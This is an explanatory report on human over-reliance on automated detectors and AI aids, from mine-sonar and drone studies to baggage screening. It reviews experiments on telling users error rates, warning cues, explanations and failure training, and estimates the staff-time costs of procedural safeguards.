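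The Safety Board found that control room staff at Marshall gave more weight to the analyst's mistaken interpretation of the alarms than to more reliable signs of a leak, such as a pressure reading of zero. To describe this as trusting people over machines would be too simple. The company learned of the spill when a local gas utility employee telephoned to report oil on the ground. At Kenwood, the people who reviewed the alarm were right, but the principal acted without knowing their verdict.

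## What reduces over-reliance?

A plainly worded warning can make people stop using a detector that has begun to fail, but only if the system giving the warning has detected the failure. Telling people a detector's false alarm rate has been less effective, and explaining its results has sometimes led people to accept more of its mistakes. Many measures also address only one kind of error. For example, a baggage screener who learns to question a detector's alarms may still clear bags it hasn't flagged without searching them.

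| Measure | Wrong alarms | Wrong silences | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the false alarm rate | Possibly | No | A briefing whenever the threshold changes |
| Stating predictive values | Possibly, by directing checks to doubtful alarms | Can increase reliance on silence | New figures whenever prevalence changes |
| Warning a user who relies too much | Yes | Yes, if the system can tell that she hasn't checked | Interruptions and some wrong warnings |
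| Explaining verdicts | Mixed results | Only if silences come with evidence too | Reading time |
| Training with deliberate failures | If it includes wrong alarms | If it includes misses | Training time |
| Judging before seeing the output | Yes, if the first judgement counts | Yes | A full search of every case |
| Second reviewer | Yes | Only if the reviewer also sees silent cases | Staff time |
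| Searching after every alarm | Limits the harm to a delay | No | Staff and passenger time |

### Telling users how often the detector is wrong

People who know how often a detector errs should be better able to judge how much to rely on it. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, with 70 adults at a Canadian university who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. Half the images contained a mine. A simulated detector drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine, and each participant used it at two alarm thresholds.

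| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Misses on 50 images with a mine | 11 (22%) | 5 (10%) |
| Alarms that were true | 87% | 79% |
| Silences that were correct | 80% | 88% |
| All verdicts that were right | 83% | 83% |

Before each set of images, the researchers told one group the false alarm rate. The other group knew only that the detector made mistakes and that its settings could change. Nobody learned during the main test whether their answers were right.

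The informed group trusted the detector more and was about equally ready to report a mine at both thresholds, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the detector alarmed more often. Knocton and colleagues suggest this shift may reflect automation bias, since mines were equally common throughout. But the information did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell mines from other objects. Participants were right on 81% and 82% of images with the detector, and on 84% without it once they had practised.

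The reported averages suggest that under-reliance was the bigger problem. By a rough conversion, participants found 60–65% of the mines at either threshold, while the detector marked 78% or 90%, depending on the threshold. Some of the misses may be clicks that landed too far from the mine to count. Even so, most participants would have gained more by following the alarms than by doubting them.

The briefing also overstated how often false alarms would occur. It said they would occur on 24% or 12% of trials, but the true share was half that because only the images without a mine could produce one. It gave no miss rate, which someone needs to judge how far to trust the detector when it gives no alarm.

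Telling people about an aid's accuracy can also make them rely on it more, as they should if the aid is good. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an experiment by L. Wang and a co-worker with an aid for identifying targets in combat. Participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. Bauhs and Cooke (1994) found that information about a system helped people judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice.

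### Telling users how far to believe an alarm or a silence

A user who is given a false alarm rate still has to work out how likely an alarm is to be true. Whoever runs the detector could calculate the predictive values and state those instead. Schuler tested this idea by reanalysing an experiment by Du and colleagues, in which 60 students did a tracking task while a detector checked drone images for threats. After each alarm or silence, the students could accept the result, reject it or check the images themselves, which took time away from the tracking.

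Students received different information about the detector before they started. The figures described the detector as a whole, and the display did not rate individual alarms. The table shows what students did with a detector that was right 74% of the time, in the second half of the session.

| What students knew | Alarms checked | Alarms accepted unchecked | Silences checked | Silences accepted unchecked |
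|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 30% | 49% | 49% |
| Hit rate and correct-silence rate | 65% | 31% | 64% | 36% |
| Predictive values (54% for alarms, 92% for silences) | 74% | 17% | 14% | 85% |

Students who knew the predictive values mainly checked alarms, nearly half of which were false, and seldom checked silences. The differences between groups were statistically significant only for silences. These students also had the highest total scores, and after silences they were right about as often as the other groups (94%, against 92% and 95%).

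That is a good way to use a detector when missing a threat loses a few points. With a real bomb it could be disastrous, because a threat was present in 8% of the cases where the detector gave no alarm. If one bag in 1,000 at a checkpoint held a bomb, the detector in the earlier example would be right 99.97% of the time when it gave no alarm, and a screener who knew this would probably search less. Telling her that the same detector misses one bomb in four would give her a reason to keep looking.

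Schuler then ran a longer experiment with 78 students and a detector that was right 67% of the time when it gave an alarm and 75% of the time when it stayed silent. One group received these values as percentages, another received them as counts, and a third did not receive them. The information made no significant difference to how often students accepted alarms or silences without checking, or to their total scores. In all three groups, the share of alarms that students checked fell from about 65% in the first quarter to about 40% in the last.

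Counts help people work out predictive values, but they may also have encouraged students to rely on the detector's silence. By the last quarter, ten of the 26 students who had read counts consistently accepted silences without checking, compared with four of the 26 with no information, although a threat was present in one of every four silences. The uninformed students came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could judge the detector's accuracy that way too. Stating a predictive value may help more where people don't get that feedback.

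A display that rates each alarm separately could do more, because it can show the user which alarms to doubt. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence figures helped people calibrate their trust better than a single figure for overall reliability did. The scouting robot's confidence figures also helped people reject its mistakes, but confidence figures did not help Bartlett and McCarley's participants.

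### Warning users who rely too much

Instead of informing everyone in advance, a system can watch for signs of over-reliance and step in when it finds them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define over-trust by two conditions that must both hold:

trust in the detector > confidence in oneself

one's actual accuracy > the detector's actual accuracy

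The system can infer from behaviour whether the first condition holds, since a user who hands a task to the detector presumably expects it to do better than she would. For the second condition, the system needs estimates of how accurate the detector is at that moment and how accurate the user would be.

The researchers tested the method with an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint on a road, participants chose whether to let the drone look for potholes or inspect the picture themselves. A gauge on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, and 50% of the time after that. People who inspected the pictures themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time.

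The system gave a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection in the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cue.

| Cue | Inspected by hand before the storm | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct reports in the storm |
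|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people mostly kept using the drone, even though the gauge and the weather were reasons to stop. Okamura and Yamada conclude that cues in general changed behaviour, because all four groups that received them inspected more by hand in the storm than before it. But only the group with the written message did so significantly more than the group with no cue. The written-message group was also better at telling damaged road from sound road (a d′ of 0.92 against 0.38), although the differences in the share of correct reports were not significant.

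Some of the reliance on the drone may have been a sensible way to save time. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers expected each checkpoint to take ten seconds of flight, plus ten seconds for an automatic inspection or 15 for a manual one. That left time for about 14 manual inspections, so the deadline alone does not explain why people without a cue did so few. By the same estimates, the written message added about two seconds per inspection, and it led to 12 more correct reports per 100.

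A weakness of the sample is that 78 of the 194 people who started were excluded because they flew the drone off course and finished too few checkpoints. The cue was also justified every time, because the researchers controlled the drone's accuracy. In practice, a system that detects over-reliance will have its own misses and false alarms. If it wrongly tells people to stop using a good detector, a persuasive message will do more harm than a cartoon that they ignore.

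The method suits failures with a cause the system can detect, such as fog or darkness. It would not help with a gas sensor that has slowly lost sensitivity, because the system would still treat the sensor's readings as accurate. Airports could estimate a screener's accuracy from the pictures of weapons they already insert into bag images. But to spot a screener who relies on the absence of an alarm, the system would also need to record where she looked or for how long.

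Frequent cues can annoy people, who may also stop noticing information that is always on the screen. Fukuchi and Yamada therefore designed a system that shows a cue only when it predicts that the cue will improve the user's decision. For each of 60 images of distorted letters and digits, participants either read the characters themselves or left the task to an AI that was right about half the time. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer.

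Before each image, a model predicts how likely the person is to hand the image to the AI, with and without the cue. The system compares both predictions with the AI's estimated chance of success. In one case that chance was 85%, and the model predicted a 66% chance that the participant would use the AI with the cue and a 35% chance without it. The cue would bring the likelihood of using the AI closer to 85%, so the system showed it. The participant used the AI, which was right.

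To predict whether a person will use the AI, the system needs a record of what she has done so far, which cues she has seen and how other people behaved in similar situations. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the model on data from 151 people, and it predicted about 82% of choices correctly. They then tested the system on 52 other people. Participants became worse at choosing when to use the AI if the researchers left out cues at random, but showing fewer cues made little difference if the system selected them.

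This is evidence that a system can interrupt people less without losing the benefit of cues, but it doesn't show that selected cues reduce over-reliance more than constant ones. The people who saw random cues had also taken part earlier, to provide training data, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two methods. The system also doesn't account for the person's own ability, so it would encourage someone to hand over a task that the AI has an 80% chance of getting right, even if she would get it right 95% of the time.

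### Explanations and stated limits

An explanation gives the user something to check, but it can also make a wrong verdict sound convincing. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on alerts about cyberattacks on drones shows both effects. Its dashboard and chatbot drew on the same evidence, including which measurements had led to the verdict and what would have changed it.

Decisions improved with either kind of explanation. The reported averages are enough to estimate where the improvement came from, assuming participants who rejected a wrong verdict were counted as right.

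| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 70% | 70% | 80% |

On this estimate, both kinds of explanation reduced under-reliance, but neither reduced over-reliance. People with the dashboard abandoned more of their correct first answers than people who saw only the verdict, but they did not end up accepting more wrong verdicts. Presumably the explanations also led some of them to reject wrong verdicts they would otherwise have accepted.

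Participants rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two almost equally (4.23 against 4.20). But people using the chatbot accepted more wrong verdicts, which a buyer could not have known from either rating. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made people less inclined to look at the underlying data. They propose making users compare the AI's claim with a particular chart before they can agree, at least when the AI is unsure. They did not test this, and it would also slow users down whenever the AI was unsure but right.

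Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included both high-confidence wrong answers and low-confidence right answers, so participants could not use the AI's confidence to spot errors. Explanations might work better where confidence helps predict whether the AI is right, as it did with the scouting robots.

Another approach is to tell people in advance what the system handles badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 images of skin lesions, along with an AI's estimate of the chance of melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Beforehand, four groups saw either no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples or both kinds. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the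 AI's verdict.

Participants took in the warning, but it had little effect on their ratings. The fifth group rated individual predictions differently from the group with no examples, though not consistently across measures. After the researchers controlled for people's general readiness to trust AI and other prior differences, the groups' scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

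The experiment shows only a small change in trust ratings. It can't show whether decisions improved, because participants didn't have to make any. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, but gave such similar ratings that they may not have distinguished between the three.

Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust ratings matched the AI's performance, while the briefing added about 3%. But some of that 31% comes from how the match is calculated. Someone who rates her trust at 70 for every prediction will be 10 points off if the AI gets 80% of her cases right and 20 points off if it gets 90% right, even if she has noticed nothing about the AI. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in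 the ratings themselves.

### Letting users see the detector fail

People may take the risk of an automation failure more seriously if they have experienced one. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, some participants encountered wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that the aid could fail. The researchers then recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at.

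People who had experienced failures during training checked more, but still not everything they should have. Those who later followed a wrong recommendation tended to be those who checked least. This is good evidence that the training changed behaviour before an error occurred, but the experiment, with only 24 people, was too small to show how many wrong actions such training prevents.

Trainers need to choose carefully which of the aid's failures to show. Seeing wrong diagnoses teaches people to check the aid's diagnoses, but gives them no particular reason to look for faults when it reports nothing. Baggage screeners would also have to see, in training, bombs that the detector had left unframed. Even then, the effect might fade over months in which every unframed bag is harmless.

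An airport could keep reminding screeners that the software can miss bombs. It would leave some of the bombs it inserts into bag images unframed, and tell screeners immediately if they missed one. If one unframed bag in 200 contained such a picture, the chance that an unframed bag showed no bomb would fall from nearly 100% to 99.5%, and a screener who skipped searching unframed images would soon have worse results. The feedback would take a few seconds each time, and some harmless bags would be searched if screeners became more suspicious.

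However, feedback teaches people to do whatever the scoring rewards. In another of Schuler's experiments, 25 students got feedback after each trial while working with a detector that was wrong 18% of the times it gave no alarm. The share of these no-alarm results they accepted without checking rose from 45% to 61%, and their accuracy on them fell from 84% to 76%. Their total scores still rose, because they spent the time they saved on the tracking task. Employers who measure screeners mainly by how fast the queue moves should expect the same effect.

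Making people answerable for accuracy may reduce over-reliance. *Check the box!*, an article about AI in hiring, reports that doing so reduced automation bias in a flight simulation. In another simulation, researchers told some participants about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system, and these participants performed better than those who received no such instruction.

### Changing the procedure

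Procedures can limit the harm from over-reliance even if people's attitudes stay the same. The next table shows the estimated extra staff time for 1,000 bags when the detector's false alarm rate is 7% and bombs are too rare to affect the total. The estimates are based on five seconds to look at a frame after an initial decision, 15 seconds for a second person to examine an image, and two minutes for a secondary search. The 15 seconds is the usual checkpoint limit, and the other times are illustrative.

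| Procedure | Bags affected | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Screener decides before the frame appears | 70 | 6 minutes |
| Second reviewer examines framed bags | 70 | 18 minutes |
| Second reviewer examines every bag | 1,000 | 250 minutes |
| Secondary search of every framed bag | 70 | 140 minutes |

If a screener has to decide before the frame appears, she cannot stop searching because there is no frame, and a misplaced frame cannot draw her eye away from a knife. The figure of six minutes applies only if she already searches every bag properly. If she has been saving five seconds on each unframed bag by skimming it, searching those bags properly would add another 78 minutes.

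Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that making people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, but it does not eliminate it. Participants in the cyberattack experiment also gave a first answer, and those with the chatbot still abandoned most of their right answers when the AI was wrong. For this measure to work, the first judgement has to affect what happens next. For example, a bag that a screener judges suspicious could go to secondary search even if the detector then raises no alarm.

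A second reviewer helps most when working separately from the first. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews who decided together were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. Two people looking at the same alarm together can easily be misled in the same way. Suppose two reviewers work separately and each misses 20% of the bombs that the software doesn't frame. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If half of the bombs each reviewer misses are impossible to see in the image, both miss about 11%, because a second review can't find those.

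Reviewing only the bags that the detector frames takes much less work, but it won't catch bombs that the detector fails to frame. Review also works only if everyone who can act on an alarm waits for it and knows the result, which did not happen with the cancelled alert at Kenwood.

Searching every framed bag, as Huegli and colleagues recommend, does nothing about the unframed ones either. But an airport could combine that rule with an independent first judgement, so that a bag goes to secondary search if either the screener or the detector suspects it. The earlier example had a screener who caught 70% of bombs and a detector that caught 75%, each stopping 7% of harmless bags. If their errors were independent, then

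bombs stopped = 1 − (0.30 × 0.25) = 92.5%

harmless bags searched = 1 − (0.93 × 0.93) = 13.5%

The airport would search 135 harmless bags in every 1,000, which would take four and a half hours of staff time at two minutes each. The share of bombs stopped would be lower if the screener and the detector tended to miss the same bombs, or if she checked bags less carefully because she knew the detector would scan them too.
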